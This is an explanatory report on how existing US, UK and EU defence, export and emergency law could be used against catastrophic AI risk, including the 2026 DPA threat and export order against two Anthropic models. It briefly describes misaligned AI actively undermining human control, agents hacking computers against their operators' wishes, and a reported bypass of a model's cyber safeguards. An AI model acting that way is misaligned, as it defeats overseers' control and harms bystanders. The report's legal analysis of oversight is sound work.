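# Using existing national security and public health law against catastrophic AI risk in the US, UK and EU

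## What a law must contain before it can carry a measure against AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or damage on a national scale. This could happen through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological weapon, through an accident, or through loss of human control over the system. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early case, on public safety grounds, for overseeing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Legislatures have mostly moved slowly since. The UK still had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026. The EU has its AI Act, but member states retain responsibility for national security. Governments do have many older laws on war production, weapons exports, epidemics and attacks on power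 grids. How far these laws can be applied to AI risk depends on their wording and on how judges interpret them.

Loss of control fits the older statutes worst. The House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people stop overseeing a system properly because its decisions are too opaque or too fast, or because they trust it too much. In the active form, the system itself undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions. Much security law presupposes a hostile person or a foreign power, and a misaligned system may involve neither.

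A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Many leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, called hosted access, which they can cut off. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall the copies.

A government worried about a model might want any of five measures, which run roughly from mild to severe. The mildest is to require developers to provide information. RAND Europe, which the UK government commissioned to study loss of control, advised governments to consider mandatory reporting. A government might also require testing before release, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants UK law to do. Third, it might delay a release or attach conditions to it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme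 under which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer hosted access. Fourth, it might leave a model running but limit who may use it, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models (S&P Global, 2026). The most severe measure is to order the developer to stop running or training the model. Regulatory statutes commonly include powers to demand documents, but powers to make a company switch off its own product are much rarer, and legislatures tend to restrict them tightly.

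### Five parts of a statutory hook

A statutory hook is a provision in an existing law that gives an authority the power to act and that might apply to AI. It helps to identify the parts of any such provision before arguing about it. Section 12 of the UK's Public Order Act 1986, which lets the police impose conditions on marches, is unrelated to AI but shows these parts clearly.

| Part | What to look for | Police power over marches |
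|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The facts or finding that must exist first | An officer reasonably believes the march may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community" (or certain other harms) |
| Thing covered | The object or activity within reach | A public procession |
| Person bound | Who must obey | The people who organise it or take part |
| Measure allowed | What the authority may order | Conditions, for example on the route |
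| Duration and review | How long the order lasts and who can overturn it | That one march; the courts |

A power can fall short on any one of these points even if it meets the other four. An officer who is certain of serious disruption still cannot ban the march under section 12, because a ban is a different measure. It falls under a separate section, which has a stricter trigger (serious public disorder) and requires the Home Secretary's consent. Nor can the officer use section 12 against a newspaper that urged its readers to attend.

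In 2023 the Home Secretary tried to lower the legal threshold of "serious disruption". Parliament had given ministers a power to define the term by regulation, and the new regulations defined it, in typical cases, as disruption that is "more than minor". The civil liberties group Liberty sued and won. The judges' reasons, as given in the Court of Appeal's *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department press summary* (2025), were mainly linguistic. "Serious" connotes a fairly high threshold and "more than minor" a fairly low one, so the power to define the word did not allow the minister to give it a meaning outside its natural range.

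Many older laws apply to AI without a strained reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a duty to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and appliances. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that this duty applies whether or not there is AI on board. Their paper *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* concludes that the agency is already equipped to govern AI in onboard systems and air traffic control. The law covers the aircraft, and the AI is a component. Existing law is harder to apply when the model itself is the danger and the statute names something else.

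### When a stretched reading survives

In the United States, a stretched reading of a statute must satisfy the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency or the president holds a power of vast importance. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court refused to treat authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" as authority to force a nationwide shift away from coal. The Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US law for controlling dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. Six justices held that a power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine, and those three refused to exempt emergency statutes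 from it. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of New York University counts at least five justices who would apply the doctrine only when the claimed authority is without precedent, transforms the official's role and has great economic and political significance. The three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs at all. If Sarinsky is right, an order to one AI company under a routinely used power should be much safer from a challenge under the doctrine than a licensing scheme for the whole industry.

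American courts also now defer less to agencies in ordinary cases. Until 2024, when a statute was silent or unclear, courts accepted an agency's reading if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges now settle the meaning themselves and give weight to the agency's view only as far as it persuades them, which depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Mark and Scher have no doubt that an approval scheme for AI models would raise a major question. They conclude that no existing agency could lawfully restrict open weights or hosted access in general, and that Congress must act. Their argument is persuasive for a standing regime but weaker against a one-off order, such as the letter the Commerce Department used to restrict hosted access to two models nine months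 after they wrote.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that go beyond the power in the parent Act (*ultra vires*), even after both Houses have approved them. The leading modern example is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016). The Lord Chancellor had a power to "vary or omit services" in the civil legal aid scheme, and proposed to use it to exclude most people who had not lived lawfully in the UK for 12 months. The court held that the power did not allow this, because the change excluded a class of people and left the services as they were. Even broad wording may not protect a minister. Lord Neuberger quoted a textbook passage saying that the more general the words of a delegation, the more likely it is that a use they literally permit lies outside what Parliament contemplated.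 Judges resolve doubts narrowly about "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend an Act by regulation, but they will not invent a limit where the scope of a power is plain. A minister who tried to bring AI models under an old Act by redefining "infrastructure" or "apparatus" would probably face the same argument that Liberty used successfully.

An EU measure must first satisfy the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets the Union act only where the treaties give it the power. The Court of Justice enforced this limit in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The EU's lawmakers had relied on their power to improve the internal market, and the court held that this was not a general power to regulate that market. The AI Act rests largely on the same power. Even where the Union has the power to act, its measures must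 be proportionate, which means they must suit their aim and go no further than necessary. An EU body that wanted a model shut down would have to explain why a delay or a limit on access would not be enough. On complex technical questions, the court gives lawmakers wide discretion and tends to annul only measures that are manifestly inappropriate.

### Five test cases

Existing powers look stronger in the abstract than when they are applied to particular facts. Five situations together test every part of a legal hook.

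- A developer trains a dangerous model and uses it only in-house. It sells nothing and publishes nothing, so a power whose trigger is a sale, an export or a release may never come into play, however alarming the model is.
- A company offers hosted access to a model, and users find ways round its safeguards. Here the person bound is easy to identify and could comply within hours. The doubt is over the thing covered, since the weights never leave the company's servers and lawyers can dispute whether answering a customer's questions counts as supplying software or technology.
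- AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, break into other people's computers against their operator's wishes. The operator may lack the intent that many offences require. The agents are not legal persons, and the computers that need disconnecting may belong to bystanders.
- Anyone can download the weights. An order to the original developer might stop further copies from that source, but it does nothing about the copies already on machines in dozens of countries.
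- Someone makes a pathogen with a model's help. Governments have strong powers over the pathogen, the laboratory and the outbreak. Whether any of those powers reaches back to the model is far less clear.

### The 2024 survey of US powers

The fullest attempt to test American law in this way is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The paper starts with a demanding target called "AI Oversight", a regime in which the US government could track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the creation of the models, and license their dissemination. It then lists every plausible or semi-plausible federal power, erring towards including too many, and ranks them in eleven groups by relevance. For each, it estimates in words how likely the government was to use it.

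| Rank | Power | Likelihood of use, as judged in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act (DPA): direction of private industry for national defence | Information powers already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export Administration Regulations | Already in use; further use likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers | IEEPA already in use; power to close electronic devices unlikely |
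| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | Consumer protection | Possible for tracking; unlikely for licensing |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 9 | Antitrust | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Unlikely |
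| 11 | Controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins | Unlikely |

Bullock and colleagues' short answer to whether existing powers could add up to full oversight was "no", partly because they thought a licensing programme for a transformative technology should almost never come from the executive alone. That answer concerns a complete regime, and leaves open whether a single power could carry a single measure, such as a reporting duty or a month's delay. The right-hand column contains predictions of what officials would do. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate how any power would fare in court, saying that too much would depend on the details of its use.

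The survey predates the 2026 tariff ruling, which removed one use of IEEPA, and the June 2026 export order, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) calls unprecedented and which the Commerce Department withdrew after 18 days. Its top entry went out of date in January 2025, six months after the survey appeared, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. "Already in use" referred to that order, under which President Biden had used the DPA to make developers report their training runs, security and safety tests.

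## National defence production powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could turn private industry to military production. Four of its seven titles have since lapsed, ending the act's powers to requisition property and to control wages, prices and consumer credit. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the president direct contracts and supplies, Title III lets the government pay for new productive capacity, and Title VII lets it collect information and sponsor agreements between companies. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, recommends the act, half in jest, as reading for a truly socialist president because it is still so broad.

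### What counts as national defence

Title I applies whenever the president deems an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defence as programmes for military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling and space, plus anything directly related (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress added emergency preparedness under the main disaster relief law to the definition in 1994, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that presidents of both parties now subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition.

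The definition probably covers catastrophic AI risk, even though it does not mention AI. A model that helps attackers break into a power grid endangers critical infrastructure, and one that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is a homeland security problem. Bullock and colleagues cite guidance from the interagency committee on the DPA that says agencies can use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. The literature on AI risk connects frontier models with all four. Loss of control also fits reasonably well, since an attack on computers by runaway AI agents is a cyberattack whether or not a person intended it.

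This reading is weakest on the word "programs", because a judge could fairly ask which government programme an order to an AI developer would serve, and preventing disaster in general is not a programme.

### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

The central provision of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511, contains several powers of very different strength. Departments routinely use one of them, the priority order. An official marks a contract "DO" or, for the most urgent programmes, "DX", and the supplier must fill it ahead of unrated work, with DX orders ahead of DO orders. Six federal agencies can issue these orders, under regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The power covers software and IT services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the obvious application to AI,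 in which the government would get access to Anthropic's models ahead of other customers but would receive the same product.

The president may also compel a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds the company capable of doing so. He may allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way, in whatever quantity and "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein relies on, describes this as the sort of language that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but hardly anyone has tested its limits since.

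Accounts differ on whether the allocation power has been used since the Cold War. Bullock and colleagues wrote that no administration had done so. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. The record supports Rozenshtein, at least for the Trump administration. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cited the allocation power in a rule that reserved certain respirators, masks and gloves for domestic use and barred their export without FEMA's approval. The rule is a modern example of officials using Title I to stop sales.

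### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" that he considers necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department, which holds this power by delegation, has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. In November 2026, for instance, Newsroom America carried the announcement of a survey by the Pentagon and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to 3D printing, apparently under this section. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

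President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the section for something new. It told Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report:

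- their training activities, and the security measures around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

Commerce said on social media that by late January 2024 it had started to require reports. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule.

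Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups called the reporting duty unlawful. Their main public arguments were that the DPA "is about production… not restriction" and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both arguments legally dubious, and they are right, at least about reporting, because a duty to report is not a restriction and section 705 does not require a declared emergency.

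Two other objections were stronger. First, earlier surveys had taken a snapshot of an industry, while the order demanded information "on an ongoing basis" with no end date. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, the first President Bush said that peacetime collection of industrial data under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of people who own and work in American businesses. The remark is not legally binding, but it suggests that a permanent reporting regime was far from what the government of the day had in mind. Second, the information must help to administer the DPA. Red-team results could help an official decide whether to buy a model for defence or protect infrastructure against it. It would be harder to justify collecting them just to learn what AI companies are doing.

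No court had ruled on any of this when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could restore the reporting duty without new legislation. Requiring reports is probably the legally safest way to use the DPA on an AI company. The power applies even if a developer only uses a dangerous model in-house, without selling or releasing it, and the statute lets the president decide what is necessary in his or her "discretion". Enforcement is weaker, because the maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The government must also keep most of what it collects confidential, so outside researchers would learn little from the reports.

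### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

The next attempt to use the DPA on an AI company was meant to remove safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that prohibited the use of Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Rozenshtein, who wrote the day after the meeting, took Hegseth to be threatening to use Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting duty, which Republicans had already denounced as overreach.

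In Rozenshtein's analysis, what the Pentagon could lawfully demand depended on whether it wanted an existing product on changed terms or a new product. If it wanted the same Claude, with the same weights, under different contract terms, it could rely on the allocation power and its broad wording on conditions. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are part of the service, that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the Pentagon was therefore ordering something new. Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 survey, thought neither argument was certain to succeed. Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation wording is so broad.

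An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards looks much more like an order for a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker objects that if Congress had meant the DPA to do this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The major questions doctrine also favours Baker's reading. The government could argue in response that retraining falls within the act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item.

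Rozenshtein draws a comparison with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to confer the authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills procedural gaps, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But it would also face a free speech argument that was only hinted at in the FBI's case.

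Commerce's regulations partly support Baker. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a supplier may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have cited both grounds. The same paragraph lets a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which describes a model that a developer keeps in-house. But all of these protections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove them for a particular order.

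A company in this position would probably comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to obtain. Hegseth did not necessarily need to win such a case. As Baker notes, the availability of a power can be enough leverage to get a result. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its product is essential to national defence.

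The same arguments would apply if a government wanted more safeguards against catastrophic risk. If "upon such conditions" allows the Pentagon to remove a developer's usage limits, the phrase would seem to allow a president to add some, for example by requiring identity checks before anyone uses a model for advanced biology. And if Anthropic is right that Claude with different guardrails is a different product, then an order to retrain a model to refuse more requests is also an order for a new product, and Baker's objection applies to it equally. The narrow reading that some safety advocates supported in February 2026 would probably then be used against safeguards they want.

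### Can a law about production restrict it?

The critics of the 2023 order had a bad argument about reporting, but the same argument is a serious one against delay, restricted access or shutdown. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Congress wrote the DPA to increase the supply of things the country needs for its defence.
2. Officials may use a power only for the purpose for which Congress gave it.
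3. Stopping or slowing an AI model supplies nobody with anything.
4. So the DPA cannot be used to stop or slow an AI model.

The claim about increasing supply is mostly correct historically. Bullock and colleagues observe that even in the pandemic, agencies used priority orders to increase and speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. But Title I has always restricted somebody. Copper sent to munitions makers was unavailable to makers of consumer goods, and FEMA's 2020 rule stopped exporters from filling foreign orders. Section 102 of the act goes further and forbids people to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce. However, the act's lapsed titles make these restrictions harder to build on. Congress once gave the president more forceful powers, including requisition, and let them lapse, so a judge may hesitate to read them back into the word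 "allocate".

The claim about purpose is weaker than it looks, because the statutory test is whether an order promotes the national defence, and the allocation clause does not mention output. A government lawyer would argue that keeping a cyberweapon out of circulation directly promotes national defence. American courts begin with the text, but a president who claimed the power to license the whole AI industry under a clause last used mainly for masks and metals would face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

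Whether a restriction supplies anything depends on the measure. A bare order to switch off a model is not a priority order, because it doesn't put one contract ahead of another, and it is not a compelled contract either. Calling it an allocation of zero seems to me a stretch.

The act's scarcity test makes that reading even harder to support. Before officials use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service reads the requirement more broadly, as a condition of every use of Title I. A dangerous AI model is not scarce in any relevant sense, because the concern is that too many people can get it.

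The most plausible restrictive use of Title I concerns hardware, because advanced chips are scarce. Bullock and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the government allocates chips only to companies that meet BIS licensing requirements. In the other, it orders companies that don't meet them to prioritise other work over developing dangerous frontier models. Both would be unprecedentedly aggressive, and Bullock and colleagues thought them unlikely.

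Much would depend on the conditions. A court might well accept a rule that buyers of scarce chips must protect their model weights from foreign spies, since this is close to ordinary supply security, but requiring buyers to pass a battery of alignment tests before each training run would amount to a licensing scheme. Allocation would also work slowly. It would reach developers that train in secret, since they still need chips, but it would do nothing about weights that anyone can download, and little about chips already installed unless officials used the word "facilities" to allocate data centres as well.

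Priority orders could achieve some of the same results with a less strained use of the law. In a crisis, the government could place rated orders for cloud computing, or for a developer's help in finding and patching software flaws, and this work would displace some training. The government would need to want the work itself, because a judge who saw that nobody used the results would have good reason to call the order a pretext. Officials could also place a rated order for access to a model to test it. This would be a routine purchase if the model were already on sale, but the developer of an unreleased model could respond that it does not supply the item, and Commerce would then have to override its default rule allowing that refusal.

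### Agreements and money

Companies could adopt a restriction voluntarily under Section 708. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, the government can convene companies to make a voluntary agreement, and those that follow it gain a defence against antitrust suits. Competitors who agree to limit output normally risk such suits, which is one reason AI companies have been wary of coordinating on safety. Bullock and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cover information about dangerous capabilities, joint research, common safety standards, or even a pause or a set pace for the growth of training runs.

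FEMA used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. On 11 June 2026, President Trump used the section's wording to make a finding in a memorandum to Hegseth about industrial capacity and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). He could make a similar finding about AI by signing another memorandum. The attorney general must also conclude that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and a company that prefers to race its competitors can decline to join.

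Title III funds production through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The government could attach security or reporting conditions to a contract for chip production, for example. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year, and in July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths miner. Such sums give the government much more leverage over a mining company than over AI developers that can raise far larger amounts privately.

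### A law with an expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, though not always on time. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. The second lapse ended when a funding law extended the DPA. The president signed that law on 12 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). If Biden's reporting duty had still existed, it would have had no statutory basis for about six weeks. Section 708 has no expiry date, so voluntary agreements can survive a lapse.

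Congress moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September. Unless Congress acts again, the act's main powers will end then. The administration kept using the act. *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), a Department of Energy press release of 8 October, announced up to $150 million for refineries.

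A longer renewal is before the House. The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) cleared the Financial Services Committee by 41 votes to 0, but in mid-August it still had no companion bill in the Senate. These are the changes that matter most for AI:

| Point | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |
| Trigger for Title I | President deems it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Adds a requirement of a declared national emergency, declared natural disaster or public health emergency |
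| National defence | Includes homeland security and critical infrastructure | Adds public health emergency preparedness and response |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Emerging technology | No dedicated subcommittee | A subcommittee that would consider AI, among other fields |

The new trigger would have complicated Hegseth's threat, because a disagreement over contract terms is not any of the three kinds of emergency. It would be a smaller obstacle in a real AI crisis, because presidents declare national emergencies easily. The bill would mainly force them to do so in public before giving orders to a developer. Reporting under section 705 would not need a declaration, and the higher fine would slightly strengthen its weak enforcement.

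### The UK and the EU

Britain has no general counterpart to the DPA. Parliament let its wartime powers over industry lapse, and outside emergency regulations only a few narrow powers remain. The Crown can requisition British ships under the royal prerogative, the remaining powers that ministers hold without statute, as it did in the Falklands War in 1982. The Patents Act 1977 lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's consent, in return for payment, but developers generally protect model weights by secrecy rather than patents. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the use of electricity, which every data centre needs, but the Act's purpose is to conserve energy and manage shortages. A minister who used it to stop a model while power was plentiful would very likely lose in court.

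In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and ministers lacked a ready power to keep them running. The government recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in a day. The Act allows a minister to direct how a steel company uses its assets, and to take control of them if the company disobeys. It does not cover AI, but its passage shows how quickly Parliament can create a direction power when a government with a majority wants one. That weakens the case for stretching an older act to cover AI.

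EU law allows priority-rated orders only for shortages. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Council, which represents the member states, must first declare a crisis on a proposal from the Commission. It can do so when a serious disruption in chip supply prevents critical sectors from getting essential products. The Commission may then require a chip factory to accept an order and fill it before its other contracts, if the factory holds a special status under the act or accepted this possibility when it took public money. The EU cannot impose such an order on most of the factories that make leading AI chips, because they are in Taiwan.

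The European Defence Industry Programme, which the EU adopted in December 2025, applies a similar technique to defence supplies once the Council has declared a supply crisis. A separate regulation on internal market emergencies covers other goods. The Commission could use these instruments to obtain chips for a hospital or components for a missile. None of them contains anything like the US president's power to allocate supplies "upon such conditions" as the president chooses, so the Commission could not use them to withhold chips from a developer that failed a safety test.

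## US export controls and the June 2026 order against two AI models

The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to holding back an AI model because Congress wrote it to get things made. Export law is meant to keep things away from people, and its main statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, has no expiry date. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used ECRA to issue an order against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off worldwide within hours. No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

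### How export law works

ECRA covers "items", which include commodities, software and technology. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", whether or not it is written down. For example, a jet engine is a commodity, the program that controls it is software, and the know-how for casting its blades is technology. BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs the priority order system, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

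Sending an item out of the United States is an export, even if it is sent by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is known as a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone other than a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or someone with protected status, such as a refugee. The term therefore includes an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not one with a green card. The act also covers reexports, from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country.

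BIS's regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule. A foreign employee in a Boston office can therefore work with a compiled program without a licence, although sending the same program to Beijing would still be an export.

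Many exports need no licence. The Commerce Department keeps a control list of sensitive items, each with a classification number that helps determine which destinations require a licence. Under end-use controls, an exporter also needs a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knows the item will help somebody abroad make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSET explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and that an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring the facts.

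When an exporter doesn't know of a risk, BIS can send it an "is informed" letter, which tells that company it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not publish it. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. ECRA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's $10,000 fine. They include up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation, and civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

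The act also exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public before issuing rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. It gave Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

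At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the most detailed account of the letter's terms, says Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States, and it would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

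Under Lutnick's order, Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic suspended them for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

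The government first eased the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, and Fable stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. According to Quartz (2026), the exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

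Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

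In a post that GovConWire quotes, Lutnick said that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". ECRA contains no general power to approve AI models, and an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of them. The act lets Commerce attach conditions to an export licence, but it does not provide for the bargain struck here, in which Anthropic made promises about its future models in return for not needing a licence at all. The result was a delayed release with conditions attached, one of the measures a government worried about catastrophic risk would most want.

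### Two accounts of the safeguard

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The government said that the danger was serious and that Anthropic would not act. An administration official said that officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and put its consumer product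 ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a misunderstanding. The company wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It considered the bypass narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Before the release, the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the order's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

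The later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration Fable had written of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it named the models, so others could check. Researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

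The government still had reason for concern, because Fable did something its safeguards were supposed to block, and Anthropic then trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Officials deciding on 12 June did not yet have two weeks of test results. Suspicion about the government's motives is harder to dispel. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had threatened Anthropic in February, celebrated the order.

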